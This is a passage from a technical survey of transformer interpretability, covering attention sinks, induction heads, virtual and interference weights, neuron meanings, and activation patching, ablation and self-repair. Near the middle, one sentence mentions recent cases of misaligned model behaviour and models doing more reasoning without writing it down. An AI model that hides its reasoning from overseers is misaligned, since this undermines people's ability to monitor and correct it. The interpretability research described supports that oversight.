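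*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate did not reduce sinks in small models. The gate's average value was 0.69, so it rarely closed, which is consistent with the last row of the table. The training objective had a large effect on sinks. Models trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention, while those trained only to answer a final question gave it 4.9%, with no loss of recall. The difference may be because predicting every token creates many more positions where a given head has nothing to contribute.

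### When different texts become hard to tell apart

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that certain inputs can become nearly indistinguishable because the last token's vector loses detail, an effect called over-squashing. They compare a text with a copy that repeats its last token once more. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two texts' final vectors become arbitrarily close as the texts grow.

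The hardware's limited numerical precision makes this worse. If a head evenly averages 599 ones and one zero, the result is 0.9983, which the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds to exactly 1, the same as for 600 ones. A head that attends mostly to the zero would avoid this, so the problem depends on what the heads have learned.

In Gemma 7B, when one run of around 50 ones was a digit longer than another, their final vectors were equal to within the precision of the number format. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct in a copying task. When asked to count long runs of ones, Gemini 1.5 answered "100" far more often than any other number, apparently estimating instead of counting.

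The experimenters also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a run of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 digits, but did much better when the zero came first. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a one also helped a lot. The architecture could therefore still produce the right digit at these lengths, and part of the failure came from how the model used its attention. These models date from 2024, so the exact lengths are a poor guide to current ones.

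### Architecture, training and the middle of the text

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the architecture produces this pattern before any training. In a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, gradients from the output were large for the first and last tokens and small in between. Removing the rotary position encoding hardly changed this U-shaped curve. The U-shape survived pretraining, though the trained model's curve also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

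Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks as $1/(H-1)!$ for $H$ layers, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. In the 24-layer example above, single-jump routes alone give a middle token 37% of an equal share of influence. The architecture puts the middle at a disadvantage, but a strong residual connection leaves it with plenty of influence for training to build on.

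Gradients also measure sensitivity to small changes, not the ability to find a fact. Wu and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy in small attention-only models trained on sequences of eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper models favoured early items but showed no U-shape. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data put the answers at the two ends and the model had position encodings. So the mask and residual connection create an initial bias towards both ends, and the training data strongly affects whether that bias harms retrieval.

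Position still matters in recently trained models. In the 2026 tests of new attention mechanisms, recall varied by more than 20 points depending on where the answer was. The models did best with answers near the beginning when the text was within the training length, and near the end when it was longer. These differences did not correspond to the amount of attention on the sink. The models were small, so the results do not show how much information the largest current models lose from the middle of a long text.

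## Trained weights: how learning turns possible connections into used ones

Developers choose a model's mask, number of layers and matrix sizes before training starts, so an untrained model has the same possible connections as the finished one. But its weights are random, and it has none of the useful pathways. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its loss started at 8.93, slightly worse than the 8.32 it would get by giving every token the same probability. After 11,933 training steps, its loss on new text was 3.38, equivalent to an even choice among about 29 tokens.

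### Virtual weights

A virtual weight measures the direct link between two components in different layers. If the first writes to the residual stream through the matrix $W_{\text{out}}^{1}$ and the second reads from it through $W_{\text{in}}^{2}$, the virtual weights between them are

$$W_{1 \to 2} = W_{\text{in}}^{2}\, W_{\text{out}}^{1}$$

The virtual weight between two neurons is a single number, the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes in and the direction the later one reads from. A neuron that writes along $(1, 2)$ has a virtual weight of 4 to a later neuron that reads along $(2, 1)$ and 0 to one that reads along $(2, -1)$.

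Two random directions are almost never exactly at right angles. In a stream of 256 dimensions, the width of Turner and colleagues' model, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.06. An untrained model therefore has weak, accidental links between nearly all its components. Training has to strengthen the useful links and keep the others from interfering much.

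### How one head feeds another

An attention head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Each has its own product of the QK and OV matrices:

| Type | Product | What the earlier head affects |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $(W_{OV}^{1})^\top W_{QK}^{2}$ | Where the later head attends, through the attending token |
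| K-composition | $W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | Where the later head attends, through the attended token |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$ | What the later head moves |

The head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" because of information about Zambia was an example of K-composition.

V-composition makes two heads act like one head whose attention pattern is the product $A^{2}A^{1}$. If both heads attend to the previous token, together they move information forward by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two tokens back. The number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, so large models have many of them.

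To estimate how strongly two heads are linked, Elhage and colleagues divided the overall size of the product of the two relevant matrices by the sizes of the individual matrices. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they found substantial K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and little else. A software bug affected their original chart of these scores, and they later corrected the chart.

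In a separate experiment, the attention patterns were held fixed and second-layer heads were stopped from passing on what first-layer heads had moved. This had a fairly small effect on the loss, which supports the finding that V-composition mattered little.

### Induction heads

In the two-layer model, K-composition produced induction heads, which continue sequences that have occurred before. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again.

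Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley", which the tokeniser splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. The model can predict "urs" in three steps:

1. **A first-layer head writes.** At the first "urs", this head attends to the previous token and adds a vector meaning "the token before this one was D".
2. **A second-layer head matches.** At the second "D", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its key at "urs" comes from the vector that the first head added, so the query and key match. The first "D" doesn't match, because the token before it was "Mr".
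3. **The same head copies.** Its OV circuit reads the identity of "urs" and raises the logit for "urs" as the next token.

Ignoring scaling, the part of the attention score that does the matching is

$$s_{ij} \approx x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, x_{j-1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the current token, and $x_{j-1}$ is the embedding of the token before the attended one. For an induction head, training has to make this matrix product give a high score when the two tokens are the same.

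The matching token also has to score well above every other token in the text. If it scores 6 and all others score 0, it gets 98% of the attention in a text of 10 tokens but only 29% in a text of 1,000. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the first token and adds little, as with other attention sinks.

This mechanism needs two layers because a first-layer head can only read the embedding at "urs", which contains nothing about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found a cruder kind of copying in one-layer models, where 10 of 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared. Such a head can repeat a token where it would generally be plausible, but it can't use information about what preceded that token earlier in the text.

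In a test on random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places, so they were applying a general rule rather than recalling common word pairs.

In larger models, the match can be looser. Luger and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". The heads that copy literally were often in early layers, and those that match more loosely were in later layers.

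#### When they form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Early in training, models with more than one layer went through a short phase, visible as a bump in the loss curve, when they formed induction heads and gained most of their in-context learning ability. The researchers measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

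The change is probably abrupt because the parts of the mechanism are of little use separately. The later head needs the information that an earlier head writes about the previous token, and that information doesn't help until the later head reads it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how the parts depend on each other in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by holding chosen activations at set values throughout training on artificial data. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce an induction head, and found that the properties of the training data affected when the change happened.

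In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length. It isn't clear how well this scaling carries over to ordinary text, where many repeated phrases are close together.

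#### How much of in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning in models of all sizes. When they changed the architecture in a way that altered when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed to match. Removing the heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. They considered this strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models was only correlational.

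Later work suggests that the answer depends on how in-context learning is defined. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, such as translating a word. Across 19 language tasks with 100 prompts each, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples. The two groups overlapped little, though heads in each group also scored fairly high on the other group's measure.

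Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads by Olsson and colleagues' measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports both results in all three models tested. Early in the text, after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads harmed predictions more than removing induction heads did. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger, which makes sense because a longer text contains more sequences to repeat.

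Induction heads in large models may also rely on more than a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested sequences where the token that follows another depends on a hidden context. Some heads represented which context applied. Setting their outputs to zero made the induction heads attend to the right token less often and harmed predictions far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

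### Why trained weights are hard to read

Induction heads were unusually easy to find because the models were small and the heads did something simple. Even in these models, a single head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries when written as a table of how each of 50,000 tokens affects each possible next token. A small entry also doesn't mean that a connection is unimportant, since another head may already have the same effect.

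Another difficulty is that features in superposition have overlapping directions, so unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them. Researchers call these interference weights if they have no useful effect or make the model worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, which trace connections on one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid these weights.

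#### A wrong connection in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in their one-layer model. It had 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so they could write every route through it as an exact product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, keeping the remaining error as a separate correction. They then calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

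One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the logits raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention route gives its highest score to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all the routes score it fairly high, while the wrong tokens they raise differ from route to route.

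To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues scored each one in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that affects the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$. Suppose the source has an activation of 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million then has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, about 13,000 times as much.

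A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it. Removing the second weight in this example raises the loss by 0.37 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.13 when another token does, so the weight is helpful if token $j$ comes next more than about a quarter of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only be harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN".

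Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, with other plausible capital-letter endings close behind. Large weights are only sometimes misleading. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go, as expected, to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters.

Looking at only one route can also mislead. Another feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Attention brings in almost exactly the opposite position signal, so the two nearly cancel. The feature activates when attention brings in evidence of computer code from earlier tokens, while negative weights from spaces and similar tokens keep it inactive on those tokens.

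#### Removing the weights

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Share removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

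But the result was still too complicated to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimated that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and when the researchers kept only the most effective 1%, the model became much worse. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better score.

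### Heads that do more than one task suggests

Researchers often find a head by studying one task and then name it after that task, which can give the wrong impression of what the head does. Partly for this reason, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for examining a head's behavior across ordinary text.

Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that this head also connects the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours. A further test showed that it strongly connects the pieces of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the example texts nor the features involved had revealed.

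Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it was most active contained such a question. It appears to find content more generally that earlier layers have marked as relevant, and to copy it when the model is about to use it. The features for "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a precise enough description to test it properly.

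Both heads affect the original tasks, so the earlier findings were not wrong. But an experiment on one task can't establish what a head's weights do in general. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which makes it easier to check what a head does across tasks.

### Whether single neurons have clear meanings

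An attention head can write in many directions, but an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because the same neuron often activates on unrelated texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output.

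One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The word "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of when the neuron activates.

In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still contribute different things on different occasions, for instance because a negative activation reverses its vector, so the finding doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

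They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is compatible with Belrose and colleagues' finding that the stream's encoding changes with depth. The tuned lens has to correct for changes in the whole sum, including the average of everything later layers will add, and the sum can change even if a particular direction keeps its meaning. If directions do keep their meaning, virtual weights between distant layers should be easier to interpret.

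Facts usually depended on many neurons, so changing a few rarely made the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also report that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so later training seems to build partly on existing pathways.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had one main role. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's selected experts to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Their colleague Nick Cammarata draws a broader conclusion in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image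 model, and that its confusing neurons were mostly due to flaws in its architecture.

The neuron counts are less encouraging than the percentages. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A full account of one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it were easy to understand.

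Neurons with clear meanings wouldn't solve the problem of interference weights either. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" is between two ordinary tokens whose meanings are already clear.

### Two attempts at clearer weights

One approach is to train a model that has few connections. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. They then tested the models on simple tasks with two possible completions and removed the parts of the model each task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

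Turner and colleagues note that making the weights sparser reduces a model's capability, which is the method's main drawback, although larger models achieve a better balance between sparsity and capability. They also cite a replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its answer. A circuit that gets the right answers after researchers remove the rest of the model may work differently when the rest is present. The method also creates a new model and doesn't directly explain an existing one, though OpenAI has tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones.

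Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained model. It rewrites the weights as a sum of components, for example

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component in this sum reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes in another, $u_c$. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into such components, so the method needs rules for choosing one. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are mostly inactive on any given input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition made the method easier to scale by using components of the form shown in the equation and removing random combinations of them to estimate which ones matter.

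Later work applied the decomposition to transformers much smaller than current models, including GPT-2. The decomposition needs its own training process, with many of these random removals, so applying it to a frontier model would take much more work. The components also pass information through the same narrow residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them.

The main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to decompose models fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. The reasons include recent cases of misaligned behaviour and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

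### Comparing with random weights

In 2025 Heap and colleagues found that some interpretability scores look good even on networks with random weights. This can happen because a random matrix usually gives different outputs for different tokens, so an untrained network can contain a direction that responds reliably to a particular word. Researchers can describe that direction accurately, but its structure comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

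A claim about learned structure therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network or suitable random matrices. Elhage and colleagues made this comparison when testing whether heads copy tokens. They looked at eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. If an OV circuit copies, combinations of tokens should raise their own logits, which gives its matrix positive eigenvalues. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in their copying matrices and in the K-composition matrices that match tokens. This is good evidence of learned copying, but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it reads.

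Measurements based on loss are less vulnerable to this problem than descriptions of when a neuron activates. An untrained model predicts no better than chance, so removing one of its heads can't destroy an ability to use context. Tigges and colleagues used neuron descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Their baselines with random directions can show whether neurons are special within a trained model, but measuring how much of that 95% depends on training would require the same test on a model with random weights.

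## Testing causes by changing activations

Weights show which connections a model can use, but finding which of them produce a particular answer usually takes an experiment on a running model. Transformers suit such experiments well because researchers can set any activation to any value and compute exactly what follows. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the forward pass as a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. In this model, the prompt is the only outside input, every equation is known, and nothing is random.

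Causes are still hard to find because there are so many variables. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and removing two heads together can have an effect that removing either alone doesn't. The equations also describe individual numbers, while a useful explanation would refer to a property like "the name that appears twice". That property might correspond to a direction in the residual stream or to a group of heads, and the equations don't show which, so researchers have to find the right variables as well as test them.

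### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and an altered one, "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a site, such as the output of one MLP at one token.
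3. Choose a metric, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".
4. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
5. Run the altered prompt, but overwrite the activation at the chosen site with the saved one and let the later layers run as usual.
6. Record the metric and repeat for other sites.

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the altered one, and patching one site in the altered run raises it to 2. The share restored is

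$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 75\%$$

Several sites along the same route could each restore 75%, so this figure isn't the site's share of the effect. Barez and colleagues point out that the ratio can fall below zero or rise far above one. If the altered prompt had given a difference of 2.9, a patch that raised it to 3.2 would have "restored" 300%.

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the answer a country in both cases. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents the language.

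The apparent effect of a patch also depends on the metric. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 30% to 76%, depending on the other logits, so equal contributions can look very different when measured in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the correct and wrong answers' logits, which is closer to a sum of component contributions. But a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial restoration, so they advise also checking each logit separately.

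*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and how the prompt is altered can change which components seem important. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones instead of adding random noise to the embeddings, which is the older method. Noise can make a model behave unusually, and if there is slightly too little of it, the model still gives the right answer.

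### Restoring and disrupting

The steps above restore a clean activation in an altered run, which tests whether the site is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Researchers can also put an altered activation into a clean run, to test whether the site is necessary. The two experiments can give opposite results for the same component:

| How the output depends on A and B | Restoring A alone | Disrupting A alone |
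|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| It needs only one of them | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. On an altered prompt that lacks "Peace", restoring the neuron alone recovers the prediction, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace".

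The neuron's clean activation already depends on the head's output and both words. Patching a late site can therefore restore the clean output even if that site does little of the computation. In the extreme case, replacing the residual vectors at every position in a layer restores the output completely but doesn't show where it was computed.

### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Zero has no special meaning for most components. The average keeps whatever the component adds on every input, but the component may never produce that value. Resampling uses an output the component does produce, but it brings in information from the other input.

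Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. They use pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise identical. If a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing the activation with $v$ corresponds to a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement, 1 on the false one and 2 on average:

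| Value used on the true statement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 5 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Dataset average | 2 | −0.5 |
| Value from the false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Only the midpoint removes this neuron's signal. Setting the neuron to zero signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. How far zero ablation shifts the signal also varies from neuron to neuron, so two zero ablations may not be comparable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score answers, offers zero ablation for cases with no matching pair of prompts, with a warning that it produces unnatural activations.

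### Direct and indirect effects

A component's total effect is the change in the model's output when researchers alter the component and recompute everything after it. Its direct effect is the change when they hold all other components at their original outputs, so that the alteration reaches the logits only through the residual stream. Its indirect effects pass through other components.

Patching a whole component measures only the total, which can hide very different structures. In two invented networks, component A outputs 2 and the logit difference is 1. In one, B passes on half of A's output and A has no other influence. In the other, A's output goes straight to the logit difference and B subtracts half of it. Setting A to zero has these effects:

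| Network | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B passes on half of A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B cancels half of A | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Path patching separates these cases by changing one connection at a time. To test the route from A to B:

1. Save every activation from a clean run, and A's output from an altered run.
2. Recompute B's output as if it had received A's altered output, with everything else that B reads kept at its clean value.
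3. Put B's new output into a clean run and let the components after B respond.

All other components still receive the clean version of A, so any change in the output must come through the direct link from A to B. The effects of separate routes don't always add up to the total effect, because a later component may combine information from two routes.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Testing each of the 1,056 heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B at each of 20 tokens would take 21,120 patched runs, and there are far more connections than components. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient of the metric $M$:

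$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every site at once. Edge attribution patching, the version for individual connections, needs the same three passes.

The formula assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate, which is often false for softmax and other nonlinear functions. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first scores 6 higher than the second, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. Changing this difference from 6 to −2 would reduce the weight by 0.88, to 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, because softmax is almost flat where the difference is 6.

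*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes integrated gradients as a remedy for this saturation. The method averages the gradient at several points between the two values, which requires more passes through the model. It still misses a component that matters only after another has failed, if that other component works at all of those points.

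### Self-repair

Such components are common enough to distort ablation results. When researchers remove a component, later ones often make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures it with the approximation

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{(direct effect of the head)} + \text{self-repair}$$

If a head directly adds 2 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the self-repair is 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about the same proportion from *The Hydra Effect*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found that later components partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the upper layers.

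The best-known case comes from the sentences about Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

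Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much more each head matters after removing the name mover heads. They score a ranking by the probability that it places a random backup head above a random other head. Their method scored 0.94. On the intact model, removing heads one at a time scored 0.60, and gradient methods scored at most 0.67. Comparing gradients before and after removing the name mover heads also scored 0.94, so the gradient methods failed mainly because they examined only the intact model.

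The high score is partly expected, since researchers originally identified the eight backups by a similar before-and-after comparison. Other evidence is more independent. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage gave a score of only 0.40. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads their method had selected fixed at their original values, Mary's lead fell sharply. But the method requires researchers to know the main components first.

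#### Backups or counterweights

Part of the compensation comes from weaker suppression, a simpler cause than a "backup" component switching on when another fails. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score. With the name movers gone, these heads lower it less. This is like the invented network where B cancels half of A.

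Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. They tested four models on judging statements true or false. In each, swapping the activations of just one or two neurons for those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the dose applied to these neurons and measured the contribution of each later component $r$, which fitted a straight line:

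$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component opposes the main signal. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two other doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

A linear response can even explain a backup component that appears inactive. If $E_r = 2 - 2\lambda$, the component contributes 0 at the normal dose ($\lambda = 1$) and 2 when the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$), although its contribution changes with the signal at the same rate throughout.

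The evidence doesn't show that this is the only cause of self-repair. The lines hold only within the natural range of activations, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes part of self-repair to rescaling by normalisation, but this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The two studies examined different components and tasks, so the mix of causes may vary.

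*The Hydra Effect* found compensation even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only reason models have backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* found that self-repair for one name mover grew as the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the names task, so the error in an ablation result can change with further training.

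Researchers can avoid this error by holding later components at their original outputs, which isolates the direct effect. They can also remove suspected backups together with the main component. These experiments measure different things, because a head may contribute a lot in normal operation even though the model could perform the task without it.

### States the model never produces

Patching can also create a combination of activations that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural, but combining the first entry of $(1, 0)$ with the second entry of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. They prove that enough such patches will produce a vector outside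 almost any natural region, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Three common intervention methods also produced unnatural vectors in real models.

This can lead to a wrong explanation even if the output changes as expected. In one of their small networks, a positive output means class A. A hidden unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The natural inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The unit outputs zero for all four.

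A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network's answer switches to A entirely because of this unit, which is never active on natural inputs, so the experiment can seem to show how the network recognises class A when it doesn't.

Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless, as when the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of a vector to zero, which leaves the output unchanged. In other cases, the unnatural part changes the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their network so that the patched vector gives class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, where a natural vector would not give C. A test in the first context alone would miss the class C output.

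For methods that learn which directions to patch, one proposal is to add a training penalty that keeps patched vectors close to natural ones with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural vectors without making the patches less successful. The penalty lowers the risk of activating an unused pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

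### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates a further problem with learned directions, using a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, researchers change only the part of $h$ that lies along it:

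$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

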